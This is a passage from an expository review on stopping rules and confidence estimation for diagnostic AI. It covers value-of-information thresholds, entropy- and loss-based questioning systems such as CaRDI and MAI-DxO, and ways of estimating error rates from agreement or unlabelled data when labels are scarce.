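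| Chance of a heart attack | Best action now | After a negative result | After a positive result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Send home | 0.006%: send home | 0.4%: send home | 0 |
| 2% | Call a doctor | 0.2%: send home | 15.5%: call a doctor | 0.68 |
| 30% | Call a doctor | 4.5%: call a doctor | 79%: call a doctor | 0 |

For the patient at 2%, the test is worth doing if it costs less than about two thirds of a doctor's call. The diagnosis is far more uncertain for the patient at 30%, but the test has no value for the system's decision because a doctor should see that patient whatever the result. This test can benefit only patients with a risk between about 0.1% and 8.3%, the range between Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds. Testing also has no value for the decision when a patient is equally likely to have either of two viral infections that need only rest, so it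 is right to stop even if the diagnosis stays uncertain.

A system that considers only the next test can stop too soon. Two negative results from independent tests of this kind would lower the risk for the patient who starts at 30% to 0.5%, and that patient could go home. The department could run the first test, call a doctor if it is positive, and otherwise run the second. This plan has a value of 0.27 before the cost of testing and uses 1.66 tests on average, so it is worthwhile if each test costs less than about 0.16. A system should therefore stop only when no series of tests worth its cost is likely to change its action.

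### Stopping when entropy is low

Many diagnostic systems measure the value of a question by how much it reduces uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

entropy = −sum, over all possible diagnoses, of (probability × log₂ of the probability).

Entropy is zero when one diagnosis is certain, one bit when two are equally likely and two bits when four are. When two diagnoses have probabilities of 99% and 1%, it is 0.08 bits. A system can ask the question expected to lower entropy most, and stop when entropy is low or no question would lower it much. This approach requires no estimate of harm, but it also ignores harm. In the example above, the quick test is useless for the patient at 30%, yet it removes about nine times as much entropy for that patient as for the patient at 2%.

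Entropy is also only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. In *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025) had one language model question another to identify a secret animal from a list of 20. The entropy calculated from the guessing model's raw probabilities stayed roughly constant as the answers came in, so it could not be used to decide when to stop. They replaced it with the size of a prediction set, a list of answers long enough to include the right one in, say, 90% of cases. A longer list means more uncertainty. In theory, their method stops when any next question would shrink the list to one answer. In practice, it stops when the estimated uncertainty is nearly the same for every possible next question.

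With free-text replies, the method found the animal 83% of the time after about 10.6 questions, compared with 65% after 10.0 questions for raw entropy. With yes-or-no replies, it found the animal only 37% of the time, compared with 57% for a competing method that planned several questions ahead. Setting the length of the list requires labelled cases, and Chan and colleagues used 100 for the animals. In a test on medical exam questions, the lists for neurology included the right answer less often than intended, which they attribute to having only 36 cases for setting the length.

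A system can use entropy to choose its questions and a different measure to decide when to stop. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks whichever question is expected to lower entropy most, but stops when the leading diagnosis reaches a set probability. If no diagnosis reaches it within the allowed number of questions, the system abstains. A language model only words the questions and turns the replies into findings. A separate program updates the probabilities, and gives a reply such as "I think so" half the weight of a clear yes.

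On 100 simulated patients, MoBayes answered about 96% of cases and was right in 85% of those. In a comparison on 50 patients, MoBayes with the small GPT-5.4-nano named the correct disease in 78% of all cases, while the larger GPT-5.4 alone did so in 60%. Kesmen and colleagues used 50 labelled cases to choose the stopping probability, weighting accuracy and coverage equally. Like the elbow in ConfTriage, this method does not account for how harmful an error is.

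MoBayes also needs a table of how common each finding is in each disease. For the simulated patients, the table came from about a million labelled records, but Kesmen and colleagues also had language models write such tables. With a table from GPT-5.4-nano, MoBayes got 76% of 50 cases based on medical licensing exams right, against 60% for GPT-5.4 alone. This is encouraging for a hospital without such records, although on a larger set of 100 cases a rival system scored 80% and MoBayes 70%. Having a table written by a language model also doesn't tell the hospital whether MoBayes's confidence is calibrated.

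A model may report high confidence before it has looked at much of the evidence. *EviDx* (Zeng, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) therefore lets a system finish only if entropy is low and the system has opened a large enough share of the sections in the patient's record. Both requirements loosen as the search goes on. Counting sections needs no labels, but it gives an irrelevant section the same weight as a decisive one. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) uses a more direct standard for psychiatric cases, but it needs labels for when to stop. Psychiatrists mark the earliest point at which the information was sufficient for a diagnosis, and the benchmark compares the model's stopping point with theirs.

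### CaRDI's comparison of asking with committing

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*, built a system called CaRDI that puts the harm of errors into the stopping rule. They give the example of a patient whose symptoms suggest acid reflux. A question that makes reflux more likely lowers entropy but may leave open whether a heart problem should stay on the list of possibilities. CaRDI therefore returns both a leading diagnosis and a list of alternatives that a doctor should keep in mind, and it can lose points on either:

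loss = ½ × (1 if the leading diagnosis is wrong, otherwise 0) + ½ × (severity-weighted share of the plausible diseases missing from the list).

Severe diseases count double in the second part. Suppose the reference list for a patient gives reflux a weight of 0.6, a heart problem 0.3 and muscle strain 0.1. If CaRDI correctly names reflux but leaves out the heart problem, the missing share is (2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 + 2 × 0.3 + 0.1), or 46%, and the loss is 0.23.

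The right answer isn't available during a consultation, so CaRDI estimates the loss from its own probabilities, then adds a safety margin in case the estimate is too low. To set the margin, Zhou and colleagues ran 441 labelled cases through the system, recorded the actual loss minus the estimated loss after each number of questions, and chose a margin large enough to cover that difference in about 90% of the cases.

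At each step the system compares

cost of committing now = estimated loss + margin

cost of asking = 0.02 per question + expected (estimated loss + margin) when it later commits.

It searches two questions ahead by simulating possible replies, and it can plan to stop after some replies and continue after others. Asking is worthwhile if it is expected to lower the loss by more than the penalty for the questions. In these settings, the penalty for a wrong leading diagnosis is 0.5, the same as for 25 questions.

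The main test used 490 patients from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic records covering 49 diseases. Each consultation began with the patient's age, sex and one symptom, and allowed up to ten questions. Zhou and colleagues compared CaRDI with six other questioning methods. The results with the language model Llama-3.1-8B include these:

| Method | Average questions | Leading diagnosis correct | Leading diagnosis wrong when the disease was severe |
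|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 33.1% | 67.0% |
| MISQ-HF, which plans ahead to reduce uncertainty | 7.7 | 66.7% | 33.0% |
| BED-LLM, which picks questions by expected entropy reduction | 4.0 | 87.4% | 8.7% |
| CaRDI | 3.6 | 96.4% | 3.3% |

CaRDI's average loss was 0.059, compared with 0.397 for the best competing method. Much of this gap comes from CaRDI's longer lists, which averaged 15.2 diseases, compared with 3.8 for the other method. When both could return only three, CaRDI's loss was about 13% lower. A list of 15 out of 49 diseases rarely omits a serious one, but it leaves the doctor with many to rule out, and the loss doesn't include a penalty for that extra work.

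A fairer test of the central idea compared CaRDI with a version that planned by entropy but was otherwise identical. Planning by clinical loss lowered the loss by 21.5% and took 3.6 questions instead of 4.0. It also reduced the share of patients whose list omitted a severe plausible disease from 39.0% to 29.9%. The accuracy of the leading diagnosis did not improve (96.4% with clinical loss, 96.6% with entropy).

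One patient with a cough and viral pharyngitis, a throat infection, shows how the two aims can conflict. The entropy planner asked about pain. The reply lowered entropy from 0.718 to 0.624 (the maximum is 1) but pointed to the wrong diagnosis. CaRDI asked about sweating, which left entropy almost unchanged at 0.723 but put the right diagnosis first. Across 980 patients who each answered one question, choosing the question by clinical loss made the leading diagnosis correct three percentage points more often, though the remaining entropy was practically the same.

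The severity weights themselves contributed little. Setting them all to one raised the loss from 0.058 to 0.060, a difference that could be due to chance. The weights count a severe disease only double, whereas the chest-pain example used a ratio of 100 to 1. They also apply only to diseases missing from the list, so if the correct disease is on the list, naming reflux when the patient has a heart attack adds no more to the loss than mistaking a cold for flu.

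CaRDI needs a lot of labelled data. It learned how symptoms relate to diseases from 100,000 records, and its language model has only a 2% weight in the starting probabilities. Zhou and colleagues used another 441 cases to decide which diseases to list, 441 to set the margin and 490 to choose other settings. Without the margin, the system stopped slightly earlier, and the actual loss was higher than its estimate for 37.4% of patients, compared with 6.9% when the margin was used. The ask-or-commit comparison works without labels, but its estimate of the loss was often too low here until labelled cases were used to correct it.

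### Estimating the value of a question without labels

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stop or Clarify?*, try to do without correct answers altogether. Their system, SEAC, checks factual claims against documents and can search for more evidence before giving a verdict. It searches again when

risk of stopping now + expected gain from searching − cost of searching

is above a fixed threshold. The risk comes from the checker's confidence, conflicts in the documents and how much of the claim they cover. For the expected gain, SEAC looks up similar situations in which it searched again, and averages how much the risk fell and the evidence improved, less the cost. It never uses the correct verdict.

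SEAC was more accurate on average than the other methods on three collections of claims, although its advantage on the smallest, with 300 scientific claims, could be chance. It counts a search as useful if the checker becomes more confident and the documents fit together better, so it would wrongly count a search that finds several documents repeating the same mistake as a success. Dong and colleagues used labels afterwards to check the estimated gains and found that higher ones went with corrected verdicts. A hospital without labels could use the method but could not repeat that check.

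### Accuracy against the cost of tests

Microsoft has tested sequential diagnosis on much harder cases. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or AI gets two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests and commits once to a diagnosis. Another language model holds the full case and reveals only what they ask for. Each test has a price from a US health system's list, and each round of questions counts as a $300 visit.

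Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses with probabilities, one picks tests that would distinguish between them, one looks for contrary evidence, one objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and one checks for mistakes. Together they choose whether to ask a question, order a test, or, if their certainty is above a threshold, commit to a diagnosis.

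| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, set for maximum accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The model o3 was about as accurate inside MAI-DxO as on its own, at less than a third of the cost, so most of the extra testing it did on its own did not improve its accuracy. Moving from the cheaper MAI-DxO setting to the most accurate one costs $4,787 more per case and yields 5.6 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases, or about $85,000 for each additional correct diagnosis. The benchmark doesn't put a price on a wrong diagnosis, so it can't show which setting a hospital should choose.

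Microsoft published newer results in *Science* on 22 October 2026. MAI-DxO scored 83% on the 304 cases and 80% on a separate set from emergency departments, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. A Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, says the doctors scored 22% on the journal cases without reference material, 36% with textbooks and internet searches, and 47% on the emergency cases. It also cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the doctors were general physicians and internists, while hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a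 study with real patients, since the simulation could not measure how patients fare.

Simulations like this need a way to handle unusual tests whose results were never recorded. Microsoft's generates a plausible result that fits the rest of the case. Doctors who reviewed 508 replies, some real and some generated, found that none gave away the diagnosis. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) uses the records of 1,834 real emergency patients with abdominal pain. If the system orders a test with no recorded result, it gets no information, but the test still counts against it. The records therefore cannot show what a different series of tests would have found, and a stopping rule that matches past doctors' habits may look better than it is.

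### Stopping in the middle of reasoning

Language models that reason at length before answering face a similar choice. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, let a model give up partway through its reasoning and pass the problem to a person or a stronger model. They count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and give the fallback a value in between. The model continues while

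P(final answer will be correct | reasoning so far) ≥ value of the fallback.

This is Chow's rule applied after every word or part of a word. If the fallback is worth 0.6, the model gives up when its chance of success drops below 60%. Davidov and colleagues proved that the rule never does worse on average than always finishing, provided the estimated chance is exact. The rule can still do worse than one that waits longer before giving up, because some reasoning goes badly at first and recovers.

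They estimated the chance of success with a small network that reads the model's internal state. On a set of olympiad-level maths problems, the language model Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When it gave up on 90% of them, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the best alternative method. Qwen2.5 went from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. Stopping early also saves computation, especially because wrong reasoning tends to run longer than correct reasoning.

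The small network learned from problems with known answers. Such problems are easy to get in mathematics, where a program can check the result, but hard to get in diagnosis. More reasoning, unlike more testing, also adds no new facts about the patient. If a heart attack and muscle strain fit the findings equally well, longer reasoning should not settle the diagnosis, and a rise in the model's confidence would be a warning sign.

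### Whether findings are independent and more evidence helps

Wald's calculation multiplies the odds for every finding, which is correct only if the findings are independent once the disease is known. Both MoBayes and CaRDI make this assumption. But findings often occur together. For example, a patient with a fever is more likely to have chills and sweating too, whatever the cause. Suppose a system starts from even odds and collects six favourable findings that each triple the odds, but they form three pairs in which the second finding repeats the first. The system calculates odds of 729 to 1, which leaves a residual uncertainty of 0.14%. The true odds are 27 to 1, which leaves 3.6%. If all six findings repeat a single fact, the true residual uncertainty is 25%.

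The same mistake would make the plan for the chest-pain patient with a 30% risk unsafe. If the second test always repeats the first test's error, the patient goes home after two negative results with a risk of 4.5%, more than four times the 1% limit. Tests that work in different ways are less likely to share errors than the same test repeated. MoBayes could use a model that allows for linked findings, but Kesmen and colleagues note that this would take far more calculation and many more queries to the language model that writes its table. Good results on DDXPlus are weak evidence that the assumption is harmless, because the patients in that dataset are synthetic.

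Checking the threshold after every finding creates another problem when confidence is unreliable. If confidence is perfectly calibrated, the system can check any number of times, and at most 1% of the answers it gives at 99% confidence or more will be wrong. But if confidence also rises and falls by chance, ten checks give it ten chances to cross 99% by luck. CaRDI's 90% guarantee applies only after a number of questions fixed in advance, whereas the system decides when to stop as it goes. The margin held in the DDXPlus test, but a hospital would need labelled cases to know whether it holds for its own patients.

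In theory, free evidence cannot make decisions worse on average for someone who interprets it correctly, and it can help greatly when an essential fact is missing. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) withheld symptoms from 1,034 patient descriptions. Five language models named the exact diagnosis first in at most 11.0% of cases when they answered immediately, and in 57.7% to 71.1% after a program had asked for the missing symptoms. However, the researchers had designed the test so that only asking could reveal the information needed, and always guessing viral sinusitis would have scored 29%.

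In a second test in the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether a food was safe for a person with a certain health condition. Asking questions raised its accuracy from 89.5% to 90.3%. The model wrongly forbade about 25 fewer safe foods, but it called 26 of 186 unsafe foods safe, up from five. Asking questions is worthwhile here only if calling an unsafe food safe is less than about 1.2 times as bad as forbidding a safe one.

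The number of questions a system asks is a poor guide to how much it has learned. In the DDXPlus comparison, MISQ-HF asked almost twice as many questions as BED-LLM and was right far less often. Extra tests can even raise the error rate, as they sometimes did in evaluations of CROS, a method for deciding when a diagnostic system may stop. Some systems stop when several models agree, but the models may agree because they have all misread the same evidence.

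## Using agreement and unlabelled cases in place of labels

Without reliable diagnoses, a hospital cannot count a system's errors on a year of records, but it can run several systems on those records and count how often they agree. Those counts are enough to calculate each system's error rate if the systems make their mistakes independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the calculation underestimates their error rates.

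### Error rates from agreement rates

The method began with patient records, in which observers may give different answers to the same question about a patient. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. The procedure starts with a guess at the truth, such as the majority's answer for each patient. It estimates how often each observer disagrees with the guesses, then revises the guesses to give reliable observers more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

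The result is a table for each observer showing how often that observer mistakes each true answer for each of the others, so missed heart attacks and false alarms get separate rates. The procedure also gives every patient a probability for each possible answer. A department could average those probabilities over the patients above a possible threshold to estimate the selective error there, and raise the threshold until the estimate was low enough.

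Walter and Irwig point out that treating the most senior doctor's answers as the truth biases the estimates for everyone else, since a junior who is right when the senior is wrong is counted as mistaken.

For yes-or-no questions, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, solve it for three classifiers, meaning programs that sort cases into categories. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂ and their errors are independent, their agreement rate is

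a₁₂ = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁e₂.

Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 gives

2a₁₂ − 1 = 1 − 2e₁ − 2e₂ + 4e₁e₂ = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

Three classifiers form three pairs, so there are three equations for three unknown error rates. Multiplying the equations for the two pairs that include classifier 1, then dividing by the equation for the remaining pair, leaves only e₁:

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) ÷ (2a₂₃ − 1).

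Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 82% of cases, and each agrees with classifier 3 on 74%. The right side is 0.64 × 0.48 ÷ 0.48, or 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so e₁ is 10%. The same steps give 10% for classifier 2 and 20% for classifier 3. Error rates of 90%, 90% and 80% would produce the same agreement rates, so we also have to assume that the classifiers do better than chance.

Other methods also assume that classifiers make errors independently. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) calculates accuracy from how the answers of pairs and triples of classifiers vary together. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell also extended their method to classifiers whose errors are linked, and their estimates came within a few percentage points of the true error rates on two real datasets. One dataset came from NELL, a program that learns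 which phrases name a city, a food and so on. Its classifiers use different evidence, such as the spelling of a phrase or the words around it.

### When classifiers make the same mistakes

Suppose the three classifiers behave as before on 90% of cases, but all give the same wrong answer on the other 10%. Classifier 1 is now wrong on 10% + 90% × 10% = 19% of cases. The shared mistakes count as agreement, so the agreement rates rise from 82% and 74% to 83.8% and 76.6%, and the estimated error rates fall.

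| | Independent errors: true | Independent errors: estimated | With shared errors: true | With shared errors: estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 10% | 10% | 19% | 8.9% |
| Classifier 2 | 10% | 10% | 19% | 8.9% |
| Classifier 3 | 20% | 20% | 28% | 17.6% |

Agreement rates can sometimes show that errors are not independent. For instance, rates of 90%, 90% and 80% could give a value of about 1.07 for (1 − 2e₁)², which no error rate can produce. The agreement rates in this example show no such problem, because the estimated error rates fit them exactly. The extended method for linked errors does not help either. It also has to estimate how often each group of classifiers errs together, so with three classifiers it has seven unknowns and only four agreement rates. From the infinitely many solutions, it picks the one in which the errors are as close to independent as possible. Fully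 independent errors fit this example perfectly, so the method would also give 8.9%.

If several systems all miss heart attacks in the same 1% of the people they would send home, an agreement check will not find those cases. If the tolerance for missed heart attacks is 1%, those cases alone are enough to reach it.

*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) raises a more technical objection to the three-classifier solution. An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of cases, so it must be a ratio of whole numbers. In the example with shared errors, the formula takes the square root of 0.676, which is irrational, so the result cannot be the exact error rate in any set of cases. An irrational square root could serve as a warning that the errors were not independent, but it would appear too often to be much use, because independent classifiers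 also make, by chance, a few more or fewer joint errors than expected.

Errors can be linked even when the classifiers have nothing in common, because some patients are harder to diagnose. Suppose 12.5% of patients have a heart attack, and each of three classifiers misses 60% of the heart attacks and raises a false alarm for 5% of the other patients. Each is wrong on 11.9% of all patients, but the agreement formula gives 7.8%, because the errors cluster among the patients with heart attacks. Dawid and Skene's procedure can handle this case because it needs errors to be independent only among patients with the same true condition.

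That weaker assumption is still doubtful for AI systems. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* that classifiers built for the same task are likely to make related errors. They used Dawid and Skene's procedure to estimate how accurately several classifiers predicted hospital admission, and its error was so large that they left it off their chart to keep the other results readable.

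The procedure can also settle on the wrong solution, because it only improves on its starting guess. *HERO* (2026) proves that without some correct answers to start from, the procedure may not reach the true error rates, however many cases it has. In *BayesPath* (2026), an AI model names the organ in each of several views of a tissue slide. Without labels, the procedure learned the model's main misreadings, such as mistaking heart for muscle. But the votes alone were not enough to tell which group of slides was heart and which was muscle. *BayesPath* identified the groups using a starting guess from an initial scan of each slide, so its estimates depend on the scan being roughly right.

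### Comparing two answers from one model

A hospital with only one language model can ask it the same question repeatedly and measure how often it reaches the same answer, which is called self-consistency. This usually takes many responses per question. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) presents a method, BASC, that needs only two responses per question during setup and one in use.

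BASC first collects unlabelled questions of the kind the model will face. The model answers each question twice, and BASC records a 1 if the final answers match and a 0 otherwise. It also gives the first response a score, which can be the average probability the model assigned to the words it wrote. The score can also come from a small program trained on some of the questions to predict, from the model's internal state, whether a second answer would match.

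One pair of answers is weak evidence of how consistent a model is on a question, since a model with a self-consistency of 60% will still give two different answers 40% of the time. BASC therefore pools questions with similar scores. If 50 questions have scores near 0.9 and the two answers match on 35 of them, a score near 0.9 should mean a confidence of about 70%. BASC pools the questions using isotonic regression, which counts each match as one and each mismatch as zero, then fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. Where a group with higher scores has less agreement than the group below it, the method merges the two and gives both the combined average. In use, the model answers once, and BASC looks up the confidence for that response's score.

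Zollo and colleagues tested nine models on two sets of maths problems and six of them on three sets of general and scientific questions, giving 36 pairs of model and dataset. In each test, BASC learned from 400 unlabelled questions. The calibration error below is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error (percentage points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words in the response | 19.7 | 0.655 |
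| Confidence the model states | 26.8 | 0.635 |
| BASC, using word probabilities | 6.9 | 0.647 |
| BASC, using a learned score | 8.3 | 0.685 |
| Agreement with 100 further responses | 9.0 | 0.836 |
| The same two-stage method trained on correct answers | 5.1 | 0.732 |

BASC removed most of the calibration error that labels would have removed. It was less successful at ranking right answers above wrong ones, and asking each new question 100 times ranked them far better. When the unlabelled questions came from a different dataset or language than the test questions, the learned score averaged 11.0 points of calibration error, against 17.5 for raw word probabilities.

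Zollo and colleagues also prove a guarantee, but it covers self-consistency only. For answers given at any confidence *c*,

|accuracy − *c*| ≤ |self-consistency − *c*| + |accuracy − self-consistency|.

The first term on the right shrinks towards zero as BASC gets more unlabelled questions. The second term is the gap between how often the model repeats itself and how often it is right, and unlabelled questions cannot reduce it. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a type of question, its self-consistency on those questions is 100% and its accuracy is zero, so BASC will learn to give those answers high confidence.

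In the tests, asking a question 100 times measured self-consistency almost exactly, so most of the remaining calibration error must come from that gap. This error averaged 3.7 points on the maths problems and 14.4 points on the other questions. The second figure is probably the better guide for a doctor, since diagnosis depends heavily on factual knowledge.

A 99% threshold leaves a tolerance of 1 percentage point, and an average error of 7 or 8 points is several times that. BASC therefore could not show that a patient's risk is below 1%, but it could help a language model decide which maths questions to pass to a teacher, which is the use Zollo and colleagues intend.

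### Training a model to abstain without labels

Another approach is to train the model to say when it is unsure. Developers normally use labels to find the questions the model gets wrong, then train it to answer "I'm not sure" to them. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, replaced the labels with the model's confidence in its own answers, calculated from the probabilities of the words. They ranked the training questions by confidence, set "I'm not sure" as the target answer for those at the bottom, and kept the model's own answer as the target for the rest.

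The experiments used six small models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 700 training questions and 700 test questions about general facts. The largest Llama model originally got 44.5% of the test questions wrong. After training with labels, it declined some questions and got 14.9% of the rest wrong. After training without labels, it answered 38% of the questions and got 16.4% of those wrong. The smallest Qwen model's error rate on the questions it answered fell from 75.9% to 31.6% with labels and 28.6% without, but it answered only 8% of the questions.

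Asaria and colleagues detected no difference between the two kinds of training on any of the six models. This does not show that they work equally well, because at 8% coverage the comparison rests on about 56 answers, too few to rule out a large difference. Training with labels is also a low standard to match, since 15% to 40% of the answers were wrong after it.

The label-free models also had indirect help from labels. To make the comparison fair, Asaria and colleagues adjusted how often each label-free model abstained until its coverage roughly matched that of the version trained with labels. A hospital without labels would have to choose how often its model abstains some other way. It could base the choice on how many abstained cases its doctors can handle, but it would not know the resulting error rate.

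The larger problem is answers that are confidently wrong. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all items were wrong with confidence too high for the method to flag. They do not say how often the models abstained in that count, but it must have been less often than in the main comparison, where the models answered so few questions that wrong answers made up only about 2% to 7% of the total. Stricter abstention therefore removes many confident errors but leaves most questions unanswered.

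Training can also reinforce confident errors. If a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, the label-free method keeps that answer as the target and trains the model to repeat it. In medicine, such errors could come from an outdated treatment guideline that appears in many of the model's training texts. The model would give the outdated advice with high confidence and repeat it when asked again, and other models trained on the same texts would probably give the same advice.

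### Estimating accuracy at another hospital

A hospital with no labels of its own may be able to use labels from the site where a system was built. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool that estimates how well an image-reading model works on unlabelled images from a new site. It requires a labelled validation set from the original site to correct the model's confidence.

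MOVAL corrects the model's confidence separately for each answer the model can give. Suppose that at the original site, the model's confidence averages 90% on the images it classifies as melanoma, but only 80% of those classifications are right. The simplest correction subtracts ten points from the confidence whenever the model classifies an image as melanoma. Other versions rescale the confidence or use a cut-off, and the full tool averages three methods. MOVAL then applies the same corrections to the unlabelled images at the new site and averages the corrected confidence to estimate the model's accuracy there.

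Separate corrections matter because models trained mostly on harmless moles tend to be overconfident when they classify something as harmless and underconfident when they classify it as a rare cancer. A single correction can get the overall accuracy right but leave both errors in place or make them worse.

Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on skin images from seven collections gathered at other institutions. Its estimates of the model's accuracy were off by an average of 3.9 percentage points, compared with 20.8 for estimates based on raw confidence. MOVAL also worked fairly well for models that outline organs or damaged tissue on scans. For three-dimensional scans, its estimates of how well the outlines matched those drawn by experts were off by 7.7 points on average, about half the error of the best earlier method.

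A department worried about missed disease needs to know a model's sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it catches, more than its accuracy. Across three image-sorting tasks, including the skin images, MOVAL's estimates of sensitivity were off by an average of 15.8 points, compared with 19.4 for the best earlier method. That is still far too imprecise to set a limit on missed cancers, because a model estimated to catch 90% of them could easily be catching only three quarters.

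MOVAL works best when images differ between sites because of the scanner or how staff use it. Li and colleagues warn against relying on it when the new site has different kinds of patients or defines a diagnosis differently, and say that changes in how common a disease is can also reduce MOVAL's accuracy. The corrections carry over only if a given confidence score means much the same at both sites. Li and colleagues acknowledge that unlabelled images cannot confirm this in general, and recommend checking a small labelled sample when the difference between sites may be severe.

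### Stopping when the models agree

Some systems have several language models discuss a question and stop as soon as they all agree, without estimating the error rate. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *From Debate to Decision* on ten-option exam questions in eight subjects, including health, law and engineering. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B each gave a probability for every option, then read a summary of the others' reasoning and answered again, for four rounds in all.

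The models disagreed at first on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions. By the last round, they had agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of these, or 23.9%. They agreed on a wrong answer from the start on another 117 questions, so all three models ended with the same wrong answer on 586 questions, or 14.1% of the total. Of the disputed maths questions, 12.1% ended in wrong agreement, compared with 31.7% in health and 34.8% in law.

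By the end, the models agreed on 4,020 questions and were wrong on 14.6% of them. Acting on every unanimous answer would therefore be better than sending them all to a person only if an error were less than about seven times as bad as having a person review an answer. That assumption may be acceptable for sorting emails, but few people would accept it for assessing chest pain.

Agreement before discussion was a much better sign of a correct answer than agreement at the end. Of the 2,195 questions on which the models agreed at the start, only 5.3% ended with a wrong unanimous answer. Disputed questions are harder, which explains part of the difference. But after the first round, the models have also read each other's arguments, so their answers are no longer independent evidence. A system that stops on agreement should at least record whether the models agreed before they saw each other's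 answers.

Wang and colleagues propose using prediction sets, like those in the animal-guessing test, and acting only when the set has one entry. They used half the questions, with their correct answers, to determine how large the sets should be. In the last round, 81.9% of the wrong unanimous answers had sets with more than one entry and would go to a person, but so would 31.9% of the correct ones.

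A simpler rule did nearly as well without using labels. It escalated unanimous answers when the models' average stated probability for the answer was below 95%. This escalated 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and 26.8% of the correct ones, cutting the error rate among those that remained from 14.6% to about 4.6%. Stated probabilities can evidently help identify errors even when the models agree. However, the rule doesn't guarantee an error rate below 5%, and measuring its performance required the answer key.

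### More varied models and outside evidence

Supporters of agreement methods have two replies to the problem of shared errors. The first is to use models from different companies, with different designs and training data, which should share fewer errors than copies of the same model.

The debate experiment suggests that this kind of variety is not enough. Wang and colleagues chose three models for their differences, yet all three gave the same wrong answer to 117 questions before any discussion. If each model had been wrong on 40% of the questions, with independent errors spread evenly over the nine wrong options, all three would have chosen the same wrong option on only about three of the 4,158 questions. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and all three models seem prone to choosing the same ones. Companies also train their models on much of the same public text, so the fact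 that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that their errors will differ.

It would help more if the systems used different evidence, as NELL's classifiers do. A program that reads the heart tracing and one that uses the troponin level can fail for different reasons, whereas two language models reading the same notes will both be misled if the notes leave out a symptom. Even with different evidence, a patient having a heart attack who arrives soon after the pain starts may have a low troponin level and a tracing that still looks normal, so the two programs would wrongly agree that there was no heart attack.

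The other reply is to bring in outside evidence that can expose a shared error. A later paper, also called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017), uses logical rules. If one classifier labels something a city and another labels it an animal, at least one must be wrong, because nothing can be both. On four real datasets, the method estimated accuracy to within a few percentage points. In medicine, a rule could flag a patient whom one program lists as never having had heart surgery and another lists as having had a bypass. But a rule catches only the errors that break it, so it would miss a heart attack labelled as a muscle strain, because the record would still be consistent.

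Known disease rates are another kind of outside evidence. If 12.5% of a department's patients usually have a heart attack and its systems together flag only 5%, they must be missing heart attacks in at least 7.5% of patients, however well they agree. This check doesn't require individual diagnoses, but the usual rate must apply to the current patients. The check doesn't identify which patients were missed, and false alarms can hide missed cases by raising the total number flagged.

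Knowing the correct diagnosis for a few cases helps more than either reply. Shanmugam and colleagues developed a method that combines a small number of labels with several classifiers' scores on many unlabelled cases, without assuming that the classifiers' errors are independent. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, it estimated accuracy to within 1.5 percentage points on average across five tasks, including predictions from emergency department records. Its estimates of calibration error were as accurate as those from 539 labels used alone. The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same source, and an error of 1.5 points is still larger than a 1% tolerance.

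## The case for collecting a small labelled sample

Statisticians object that none of these methods can guarantee an error rate at a new hospital without some labelled cases from that hospital. They propose labelling a few hundred or a few thousand cases there to set or test the threshold. Some methods meant to reduce labelling already need a few labelled cases. CaRDI, for instance, often underestimated its losses until it added a safety margin based on labelled cases.

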